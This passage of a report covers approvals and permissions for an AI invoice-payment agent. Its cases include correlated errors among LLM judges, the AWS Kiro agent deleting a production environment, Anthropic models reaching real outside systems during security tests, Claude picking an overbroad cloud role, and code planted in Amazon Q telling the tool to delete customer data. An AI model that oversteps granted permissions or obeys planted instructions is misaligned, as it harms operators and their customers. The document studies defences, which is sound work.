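That figure may overestimate the correlation for payments. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the reference labels, which make every good judge look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in their main panel of open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, and bad labels would matter much more for models that are wrong 8% of the time.

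Other studies support this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families amounted to about two independent judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one automated judge of a different kind, even when they reasoned for longer. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor way to detect shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found GPT-4.1 and Claude models confident in wrong answers they shared, but on only a handful of questions.

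Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors. The average error correlation between the leading models and the open-weight ones was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues say that mixing also gave the most accurate majority vote, but their results support this on only one of two datasets. On the other, RewardBench, the three leading models did better without the open-weight ones. Mixing is even less attractive if every signer can veto a payment, because a weak model would block many good payments.

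A company also cannot work out the risk for a large panel from the correlations between pairs of reviewers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations do not determine how often every judge is wrong at once. For example, suppose three reviewers each miss half of all wrong payments, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independence predicts. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to a quarter. To find out, the company has to test the whole panel on payments it knows to be wrong.

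People may be more independent of each other than models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But these are older models, and forecast errors are correlated whenever an event surprises everybody, so the gap may be smaller for invoices.

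### Does a second checker make people careless?

Unlike models working separately, people know that a colleague is also checking, so they may make less effort. Psychologists call this social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments that tested for it, each with about 60 participants. They searched 320 mammogram-like images for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a pair.

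In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the letters, and pairs found 70.9% between them. Two independent searchers, each finding 39.8%, would together have found about 64%. The pairs did better because each member found slightly more than the solo searchers did, so there was no sign of loafing, though the difference could be chance.

In the second experiment, the second searchers saw marks that seemed to come from a reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first searchers. In the last quarter of the images, the supposed partner missed all nine letters. The second searchers found 34% of them, about the same as people working alone (36%), so their shorter searches did no measurable harm here.

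Neither experiment supports the common worry that a second checker makes the first one careless. When their partners would see their marks, first searchers spent, if anything, longer than people working alone. The worry has better support when two people work at the same time. Cymek describes experiments in a simulated chemical plant where each person verified fewer automated decisions in a pair than alone. In one, the pair together verified no more than a single person.

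When people work in sequence, the second person is more likely to make less effort. In an earlier study that Cymek reviews, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. The invoice company should therefore hide the first signer's decision until the second signer has decided. A label such as "already approved by the automated reviewer" could undo much of the benefit of a second check.

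### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks but rarely did so independently. Many of the checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. Errors were no less frequent or serious after primed checks than after a single nurse's check. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

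Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules did not require, but nurses who choose to do an extra check may be more careful anyway.

A second check can also fail when both people check the step that contains the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses did their double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. Emergencies are an especially hard test of double-checking because people work under time pressure.

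*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Most of the studies that compared double with single checks did not establish whether the double checks were independent. One summary of the review reports that one of its three best studies found fewer errors with double checking, but NursingCenter (2019) reports that two did.

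Some results are more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found in a simulation that two nurses identified more errors than one. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses under double checking and 2.98 under single checking, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. If each check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is a rough estimate, because the error rates and the checking time come from different hospitals, but it explains why *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, in which the medication-safety institute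 ISMP replies to the review, defends judicious use of double checks rather than a check on every dose.

### Fraud and stolen keys

The hospital studies measure honest mistakes. A second signer is also supposed to prevent fraud, and the experimental evidence for that is mixed. In the laboratory game in *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people deciding together offered as many bribes as one person when the game was played once, but fewer when it was repeated. In some other bribery games, pairs have behaved more corruptly than individuals. If both people gain from the bribe, one may talk the other into it. A company gets more protection from a second signer who gains nothing from the payment.

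The case for a second signer is stronger when the threat is a stolen key or a hijacked agent. Even with β at 0.1, requiring two signers instead of one cuts the chance that an attacker controls enough of them from 0.05 to 0.0070. Protection against attackers is also a better reason to keep a person alongside an automated reviewer than the 14 cents a colleague's check would save on average. An attacker who finds wording that fools the model can use it on every invoice, but still has to get each large payment past someone who can phone the supplier.

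## Failures caused by misconfiguration

A second signature protects the company only if the agent's permissions prevent it from acting without one. An ordinary mistake in setting those permissions can remove the protection, even when there is no attacker. Such a mistake seems to have started an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that one of Amazon's own AI tools had interrupted an AWS system for 13 hours. The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, says engineers had let a coding agent called Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave these tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them. Such changes normally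 needed a second person's approval, but this time the engineers did not have to get it.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". By its account, the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected". A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

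The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It apparently does not deny that something went wrong, since a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon blames the December outage on the role, the newspaper's sources blame the agent that used it, and both can be right. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who knows the team's procedure would usually ask a colleague first. If the two-person rule is only a working practice, an agent using an engineer's role may not be bound by it. Neither account explains exactly how the change escaped review, so this is only the most likely explanation.

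Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it takes any action. If the engineer who started the agent also answers that request, no second person has approved the action.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack observed that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule has to apply to the role to bind an agent, so that the production system rejects any deletion without a second signature, whoever requests it.

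Restricting agents would not have prevented a later Amazon outage. Amazon said that only one of several failures on its shopping site, reported in March 2026, involved an AI tool. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error do more damage than they should have. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. By Amazon's account, a person made the change, so only a limit on what one person can change would have contained the error.

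### Seven recurring errors

The invoice company could make the same kind of mistake in several ways:

| Error | What the company intended | What the system does | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard permission | The agent pays approved suppliers | A rule for "any account" lets it pay anyone | Search the policy for a permitted payment to an unapproved account |
| Inherited role | A colleague releases each large payment | The agent uses a clerk's login, which can also release payments | Try to release a payment with the agent's credential |
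| Standing grant never withdrawn | The agent pays a builder during a renovation | The grant still works a year later | Compare grants with recent payments |
| Rule that misses its action | The agent asks before it deletes a record | The rule names "delete", but the tool is called "purge" | Call the real tool and expect it to wait |
| Check that fails open | The software looks up every account | Payments go through when the database is down | Disconnect a test database and expect a refusal |
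| Approval switched off | Staff skip the prompts for one afternoon | The prompts stay off | Compare the live settings with the approved ones |
| Emergency override left open | A manager can release payments alone during an outage | The manager can still do so next month | Try the override after the outage |

Nobody knows how common each error is. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still calls for work to document how organisations handle agents' permissions and how far practice departs from policy. The best figures on wildcards come from Anthropic. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that permits some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% permit every shell command and another 43% permit interpreters such as Python, which is almost as broad because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. If these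 are percentages of all active users, nearly half have given the agent a wildcard, but if they are percentages of those who wrote a rule, only about a quarter of active users have.

Most of these users probably wanted the agent to run their tests without asking. An agent can also choose overly broad permissions itself. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

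An access token with overly broad permissions contributed to a security breach in Amazon Q's coding extension in 2025. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker uploaded code instructing the tool to delete data from customers' computers. AWS, quoted by TechTarget, traced the problem to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the extension's build settings. A read-only token would not have let anyone change the code.

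Standing grants cause trouble because people add them when a prompt annoys them and have no similar reason to remove them. The share of Claude Code users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The commercial agents examined in *How Agents Ask for Permission* let users change their rules later, an option that most research proposals overlook. In Yan's study, 148 unrequested actions went ahead in the group with standing rules. Of these, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule and people approved the other 133 when asked, so the grants were the smaller problem in that study. But it covered a single simulated day, too short for a grant to outlive its purpose. The token at PocketOS was a forgotten grant as well as an overly broad one.

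A rule can fail to apply because the software misidentifies a tool. For example, a rule against deletion has no effect if the software labels a deletion tool as an editing tool. Yan also built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules such as "ask before deleting". A language model labels what each tool can do based on its name and description, and the program uses those labels to apply the rules. On 100 held-out test tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human annotators' for 69%, and its main label was right for 90%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the match would probably be better on ordinary ones.

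Yan's program asks the user when no rule matches, when the model is unsure or when the model is unreachable. This is safer than failing open, as Cedar can when a forbid rule produces an error. Such an error can go unnoticed for months because the check works under normal conditions.

People switch approval off because it interrupts them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without approval prompts. That figure is undated, but the figures beside it are from June 2026, and the share may have fallen since auto mode became the default for many users that August. Anthropic also reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. This comes from a post promoting auto mode, but it makes sense that people will accept a check more readily if it rarely interrupts them. A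 company can also set the permission mode centrally.

It is difficult to find a clear case of an agent using an emergency override that somebody had left open. The nearest parallel is a loosely controlled power to dismiss warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty environments for training the company's models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

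An emergency override needs similar limits. Only a named person should be able to use it, and it should cover only the actions the emergency requires and end automatically after a few hours. The agent should not be able to use it, since an agent that cannot finish its task may treat any delay as an emergency. Someone other than the person who used the override should confirm that it has ended.

### Isolation that nobody tested

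Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to take place inside simulated networks built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about this, and neither had checked.

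The isolation therefore existed only as a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. In one test, the made-up company shared its name with a real website. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks such names but missed this one. The check has to be repeated before each run, because somebody may register the name after the first check.

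Reviewing the records afterwards did not reliably find the error. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run. It attributes the underlying issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

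An open connection is there whatever the model does with it, so a single attempt to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before the first run should have revealed the problem. Searching for the damage meant looking for rare events among thousands of runs full of legitimate simulated attacks.

Anthropic now asks its partners to run these tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the access keys should be kept outside the test environment. It also asks partners to verify this configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. Anthropic has also applied the deny-by-default principle to its own computing clusters, which block all outgoing traffic unless it is explicitly allowed.

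Prompts should now phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, but it cannot enforce the limit. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later also blamed the models' behaviour. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

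### Finding out what a policy permits

Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" implies that nobody had checked the role's permissions against the ones someone expected it to have. If the company writes down the expected permissions as a second policy, a program can compare the two.

Let sem(P) be the set of all requests that the agent's policy P permits. Let B be a policy that permits everything except what must never happen. P is within bounds if

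sem(P) ⊆ sem(B)

which means that B also permits every request that P permits. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this method to check Cedar policies that a language model has written. Cedar's own tools translate both policies into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a request that P permits and B does not.

Suppose B rules out payments to accounts whose number has changed without confirmation, and somebody accidentally deletes rule 4 from the invoice policy. The solver would return a counterexample, such as a payment of 600 euros to an unconfirmed account for an unpaid order. The finance department can judge that example without reading the policy. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the proof covers every possible request, while ordinary tests cover only the ones somebody thought of.

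Cutler and colleagues showed that the translation is decidable, sound and complete. The solver can therefore always reach an answer in principle, a "within bounds" result can be trusted, and each counterexample is real. They achieved this by limiting what the language can express, so a company that writes its rules in a general programming language cannot count on the same guarantees.

Cedar's tool for comparing two versions of a policy uses the same search. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the tool can also prove that a rewrite has changed nothing.

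This analysis covers only the rules it is given. The invoice policy would pass even if the agent also had a clerk's login that let it pay without consulting the policy. The analysis also assumes that the running software matches the formulas. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's evaluator is handwritten and that Cedar's developers check it against the formal model with random tests. The paper's method generates the enforcement code from the specification, so deny by default follows from a proof, but its language can express fewer rules. None of the 21 research proposals reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* proves that its enforcement is correct, so companies also have to test the running system.

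### Tests that expect a refusal

Programmers usually test that a permitted request succeeds. A policy that allows every request passes all such tests, and so would a policy with any of the seven errors in the table. The company should therefore also keep a list of requests that must fail, and test them using the same route and the same kind of credential as the agent.

For the invoice agent, the list could include a payment to an unconfirmed account, a 4,800-euro payment without an approval, and an attempt to release a payment with the agent's own login. The company should run these against a test copy of the payment system, so that a failed check does not cost it money. A similar test might have exposed the problem at AWS, if somebody had taken on the engineer's role in a test environment and requested a deletion without a second signature.

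A refusal test can pass for the wrong reason. If the test credential has expired, the system refuses every request, so a broken policy appears to work. Each forbidden request therefore needs a matching permitted request that differs in only one respect. If a payment to a confirmed account succeeds and the same payment to an unconfirmed one fails, the confirmation rule is probably working. The reason given in the refusal provides a further check.

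To find a check that fails open, the company has to break something on purpose, for example by disconnecting the supplier database, making the approval service time out or removing a field that a forbid rule reads. The payment should stop in each case. The company should repeat these tests after every change to the policy, the agent's software or the bank connection, because any of these can alter the route a payment takes.

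### Removing permissions that nobody needs

A policy can pass all these tests and still permit more than the agent's work requires. The simplest way to find the excess is to compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, as Silverlock's procedure does with logs. If the invoice agent has been able to issue refunds for six months and has never done so, somebody should ask whether it needs that permission. Usage alone cannot show which permissions are excessive, because the agent may need a permission only rarely, which Silverlock allows for, or may use a broad permission every day for work that a narrower one would cover.

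*Aletheia* (2026) describes an experiment that tests more directly whether an agent needs a permission. Software projects often contain written rules for coding agents, and following a rule may require permissions such as network access. Aletheia runs the same coding task in two sandboxes, one with all the permissions and one with a permission removed. If the agent completes the task in both, Aletheia reports the permission and the rule that calls for it as suspicious. The result applies only to the tasks tested, so a person should consider rare but legitimate uses before removing either.

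The company could instead grant each permission for only one task, as Progent and Silverlock's model do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) claims that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable the agent becomes. That is true, but the agent may find another credential with the same powers, as happened at PocketOS.

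### Reviewing changes and letting permissions expire

A change to the policy can authorise thousands of later payments, so it deserves at least as much care as one large payment. Somebody other than its author should approve it, and the agent should be unable to write or approve policy changes. A reviewer who sees only the edited text may miss its consequences, so the approval request should include examples of what the change newly permits. The solver can generate these examples. For the deleted rule 4, the reviewer would see the payment to the unconfirmed account.

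The review also has to cover the settings around the policy, including who may use a role and which permission mode the agent starts in. Comparing the live settings with the last approved version each day will reveal changes that somebody made directly, perhaps during an emergency. Anthropic says it uses automated review to check changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. That kind of review doesn't cover changes made by other routes, so the daily comparison is still needed to find them.

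Expiry dates limit the risk from permissions that were right when granted but have since been forgotten. If an agent's permission to pay a builder ends with the renovation, a later payment fails visibly and somebody has to decide whether to renew the grant. However, a grant that is still needed may expire on a Friday evening when wages are due. After one such failure, staff will be tempted to set every expiry date ten years ahead. A warning a week before the date, with a list of what the agent has used the grant for, gives them time to renew it properly. If nobody responds, the grant should still expire.

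## Failures caused by compromise

Refusal tests and expiry dates catch honest mistakes. An attacker who takes over part of the system can misuse it without changing its settings, so it still passes every test. The company therefore also needs to know how much it could lose if an attacker controlled each part.

### One component at a time

Suppose the invoice company has correctly set up the gateway and signed approvals described earlier, and its approval service refers each large payment to a colleague. The gateway pays from a separate account that holds 150,000 euros, about a week's payments.

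The table assumes that the attacker controls one component and that the others work.

| Attacker controls | What still holds | Loss that remains possible | Safeguard that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The policy and the need for a signature | Payments of up to 1,000 euros that match an order but should not go out, for instance because the goods never arrived | Running totals, and a check that the goods arrived |
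| Display | The policy, including its check of the payee's account | A large payment that the colleague would have refused if the display had been accurate | A second display, built by different software |
| One approver's key | The policy | Any large payment that the policy lets one colleague approve | A second signer, and quick removal of the stolen key |
| Enrolment of approvers | The policy | The same payments, however many signers the policy requires | A second person's signature on every new key |
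| Gateway or policy store | The bank's own limits | The 150,000 euros, plus any top-ups | A low balance, or a bank that checks the signatures itself |
| Approval service | The approvers' signatures, if the gateway checks them | Late payments, or any large payment the policy lets a colleague approve if the gateway takes the service's word | A gateway that verifies each signature |
| Resource (the bank) | The company's own signed records | Everything the company keeps at that bank | Money at a second bank, and records of what the company approved |

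The table counts only money. An agent that can read supplier records and send email could also leak those records without proposing any payment.

An attacker can use a stolen key only if they can also get a payment proposed, for instance by sending the agent a false invoice. Requiring several keys helps less if attackers can obtain all the required keys. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency thefts, lists two cases from 2022. Thieves took 100 million dollars from Harmony after compromising two of its five signers' keys, and 624 million from Ronin after compromising five of nine.

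If approvers hold their own keys, the operator of the approval service cannot forge their signatures. According to Schrock, a dishonest operator could still withhold requests or show approvers a misleading display. The display therefore needs protection from the operator, just as the list of approvers does.

A compromised approval service is more dangerous if other components rely on its decisions. In the preprint *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out that any number of signers can endorse the same bad payment if they all trust one such service. Their design adds a separate budget. In tests with artificial payments, their program rejected all 1,200 invalid requests. When they deliberately compromised the service that certifies customers' instructions, malicious requests got through, but the budget still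 capped the total.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although every signature on the transaction was genuine. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

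Bybit kept a reserve of ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. From time to time it moved some to a hot wallet, which is online and pays customers' withdrawals. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that each transfer from the cold wallet needed at least three signers. On 21 February the signers approved an instruction that looked like a routine transfer between the two wallets but replaced the program controlling the cold wallet with one the attackers had written. The attackers then took everything in the wallet, which was 401,347 ether and some other assets.

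The attackers got in through Safe{Wallet}, an outside service for wallets that need several signatures. Bybit's signers used its web page to approve transfers. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that the attackers broke into a developer's laptop on 4 February and took over the developer's cloud sessions. Malicious code was on the page from 19 to 21 February, but the page worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the code sent a different transaction to be signed while the page still showed the original. FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

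The wallet's program had been through a security audit but the approval page had not, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*. The signers had one accurate source, their hardware signing devices, which received the real transaction. But Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices would have shown and found the real and false versions easy to confuse, because both consisted largely of long codes. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type that January, so even a signer who noticed the type might have approved it. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers did not check the full details on the device.

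A fourth or a tenth signer would have opened the same page and seen the same routine transfer, so each would have added only a small chance that somebody would decipher the codes on the device. In the terms used earlier for common-cause failures, β was close to 1.

A threshold on the amount would not have helped either, because the transaction the signers approved moved no money and only changed who controlled the wallet. For this reason, Syed and colleagues treat any change of control as an administrative action with its own approval procedure, even if its immediate value is zero.

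### What an independent check would have added

An independent check has to start from the transaction itself and use software the attackers have not touched. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends calculating the intended transaction's fingerprint on a second computer, so that signers can compare it with the one on their devices. At Bybit the fingerprints would have differed. Trail of Bits admits that it is partly guessing at Bybit's procedures. People who compare long codes every week may also stop doing it carefully.

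A signing device with its own readable display would require less effort from signers. Rivas and colleagues say such a device can protect signers even when attackers fully control their laptops. However, the wallet Bybit used could run almost any instruction, and no device could have described them all in plain words. If the wallet had allowed only transfers, its instructions would have been easier to display, and it could not have carried out the attackers' instruction.

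Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, such as "transfer only to our own wallets". This would probably have been the most reliable check, because it would not depend on people who tire of reading codes. But the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, and the wallet accepted it from anyone with enough signatures. A service that only monitored transactions could have raised an alarm. To block the transaction, the service would have needed to hold one of the required keys, or the wallet would have needed to enforce the rules.

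No AI agent was involved in the theft. Bybit used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft. According to Communications of the ACM, the developer's laptop and the altered page were probably outside that system's scope.

The weakness would be the same if an agent had proposed the transfer. The invoice company has this weakness if one supplier provides and can update both the gateway and the approval page, because one tampered update could then change the payment and hide the change. The company can reduce the risk by having the colleague approve the transfer based on the payee and amount shown in the bank's own app.

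### Two parties for changes to the controls

The Binance attackers did not need to deceive any signers. An exchange's signing system checks each withdrawal against its policies and then signs it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains that anyone who controls this system can therefore move money without stealing a key. According to the exchange's incident report, as summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. They then used an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, and found that one had permission to deploy software. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to install a program that launched the theft.

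Installing software on a system that signs payments, or adding an approver, needs a second person's approval, just as a policy change does. If one person can do any of these alone, an attacker who controls that person's account can remove the need for a second signature or supply it. The invoice company might require two signatures on payments above 1,000 euros, but an administrator who can change that threshold alone can raise it to a million euros and remove the second signature for payments below that amount.

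A second approval might not have stopped the attack on Binance, because the attackers controlled three employees' computers. If colleagues had used those computers to approve software, the attackers could perhaps have approved their own software. The second approver needs a key on a separate device, as for a payment.

Requiring two signatures for every change would also slow the response to an attack. Designers usually address this by letting one person reduce what the system can do but requiring two people to expand it. Any manager could then pause payments, lower a limit or remove a key, but reversing any of these would take two managers. One malicious manager could still stop all payments, but that is usually less harmful than sending them to a thief.

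Syed and colleagues describe two easily missed ways that authority can expand. Restoring a system from an old backup can bring back an old policy and keys the company has since removed. An emergency procedure that moves money to safety can also move it to a thief, so the power to pause should not include the power to transfer. In Schrock's draft, the approver signs a fingerprint of the policy as part of the approval, so any later edit to the policy, even an unnoticed one, invalidates the approval.

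### Where the regress ends

If two existing approvers must approve each new one, the first approvers must be authorised another way. In Schrock's draft, the organisation signs the list of approvers with a key it holds itself, preferably in a hardware device. If an outside firm runs the list, each new entry also needs a signature from one of the organisation's administrators or from several existing approvers.

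The list starts empty, so nobody on it can approve the first administrators. The owners have to identify them in person, much as they tell a bank who may operate the company's account. After that, the company can keep the top key in a safe that takes two people to open. Using the key is slow, but the company should need it only a few times a year.

The company also has to trust some parties it cannot supervise, including its bank, the maker of the phones and its software suppliers. Bybit's security depended on a laptop at Safe that probably no one at Bybit had thought about. Listing these dependencies helps the company find any that could defeat several safeguards at once, although it does not remove them.

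### Limiting the loss

A company can limit the damage from compromises it cannot prevent, but short-lived credentials help less than people often assume. When one token expires, malware on a developer's laptop can wait for the next. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe's developers had to log in again with a second factor every 12 hours. The attackers instead took over a developer's active sessions, and had to work during that developer's hours.

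**Spending limits** work even if every other control fails, provided the attacker cannot change them. The surest limit is the amount of money within reach. Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, a preprint that builds on Syed and colleagues' design, keep most of the money in a reserve with separate keys. If attackers steal all the keys to the online wallet, then

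maximum loss = opening balance + money received during the attack

The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that the Binance attackers kept their access and repeatedly took new deposits.

Suppose an attacker controls the invoice company's gateway for ten days, during which the company tops up the account once with 150,000 euros. The attacker can take 300,000 euros. If the company instead tops up 30,000 euros each morning, after comparing the previous day's bank statement with its orders, the attacker gets 30,000 euros before somebody notices. Without this comparison, automatic top-ups would keep refilling the account for the attacker. As with any cap, legitimate payments may have to wait on a busy day.

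**Delays before large effects** give people time to notice. The main part of the Binance theft took about 20 minutes, so a one-hour delay on large transfers would have outlasted it. In Cui and colleagues' design, a large payout first goes to a holding address for a set number of Bitcoin blocks (batches of transactions). During the wait, someone with a separate recovery key can immediately return the money to the reserve. On a test network, payouts with a six-block delay took seven blocks to confirm, compared with one for direct payments. Six blocks take about an hour on the real network. As with Railway's 48-hour window, somebody has to notice in time, and the recovery key must be out of the attacker's reach.

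Revocation stops new approvals but does not recall signatures that attackers already hold. Before the Binance theft, the attackers prepared 50 signed authorisations so that at least one would be valid when they needed it. Cui and colleagues record pauses and permissions to sign in a single sequence, so their order is clear. Any payment permitted before a pause still counts against the spending limit, because the money may yet leave.

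Revocation also has to happen before the attacker finishes. Cui and colleagues set up a decoy service that cannot sign or spend anything, and revoked credentials used on it. In simulated attacks, this cut the payments permitted through stolen credentials from 20 out of 33 to 9, but also revoked one good credential. Ordinary activity logs with the same evidence could also trigger revocation, so the decoy is worth adding only where those logs have gaps.

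### Finding out what happened and getting the money back

Two minutes after the Bybit transaction, the attackers replaced the altered files on Safe's page with clean ones, according to investigators cited in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. They also removed their malware from the developer's laptop and cleared its command history. The invoice company should therefore send its logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not let the gateway or its administrators alter old ones.

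A dishonest log operator might still show the auditor one version and the company another. Schrock recommends that independent witnesses periodically sign the log's current state so that anyone can detect conflicting versions. Such a log lets the company work out which payments to challenge and which credentials to replace after a theft, though it cannot prevent the theft itself.

After a compromise, the company should first pause payments, then ask the bank to recall the unauthorised ones, and only then rebuild the affected machines. It should replace every credential those machines could have read. Some losses are still permanent. Binance detected an engineer's infected laptop in June, replaced it and changed its credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.

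How much stolen money is recovered depends mostly on whether anyone can freeze it. The Hacker News reported in March 2025 that only 3% of Bybit's losses had been frozen, although 77% remained traceable. According to *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026), about half of the Binance money was soon frozen because the companies that issue some of the stolen currencies can block them. The thieves knew this, and in just under 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of these currencies for $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze. The invoice company has a similarly short time to reach its bank.

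### Harms that no approval scheme prevents

An approval scheme has no effect on actions that the policy already allows. If the agent may pay 600 euros for any unpaid order, nobody will receive an approval request when it pays for goods that arrived broken. Approval also cannot prevent harm from inaction. A hijacked agent can fail to pay the electricity bill, and an attacker who controls the approval service can hold back every request.

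A colleague can also approve a bad payment after seeing an accurate and complete request. For example, a fraudster may have registered as a supplier months earlier and talked an employee into placing an order. The account, amount and order all match, so the colleague signs. Syed and colleagues exclude the equivalent case, a customer who knowingly approves an attacker's address, from the attacks they claim their design prevents.

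Schrock suggests tracking how long approvers take and how often they refuse. A signature within a second or two suggests that the approver didn't read the request. A low refusal rate, like the one implied by Claude Code's 97% approval rate, is harder to interpret. Neither measure can identify a payment that an approver read carefully but misjudged.

Two signers may also conspire, one person may control two enrolled identities, or a criminal may threaten an approver's family, as happened in Belfast. The signed records show whose keys approved the payment, which may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but they do not protect an approver who signs under threat.
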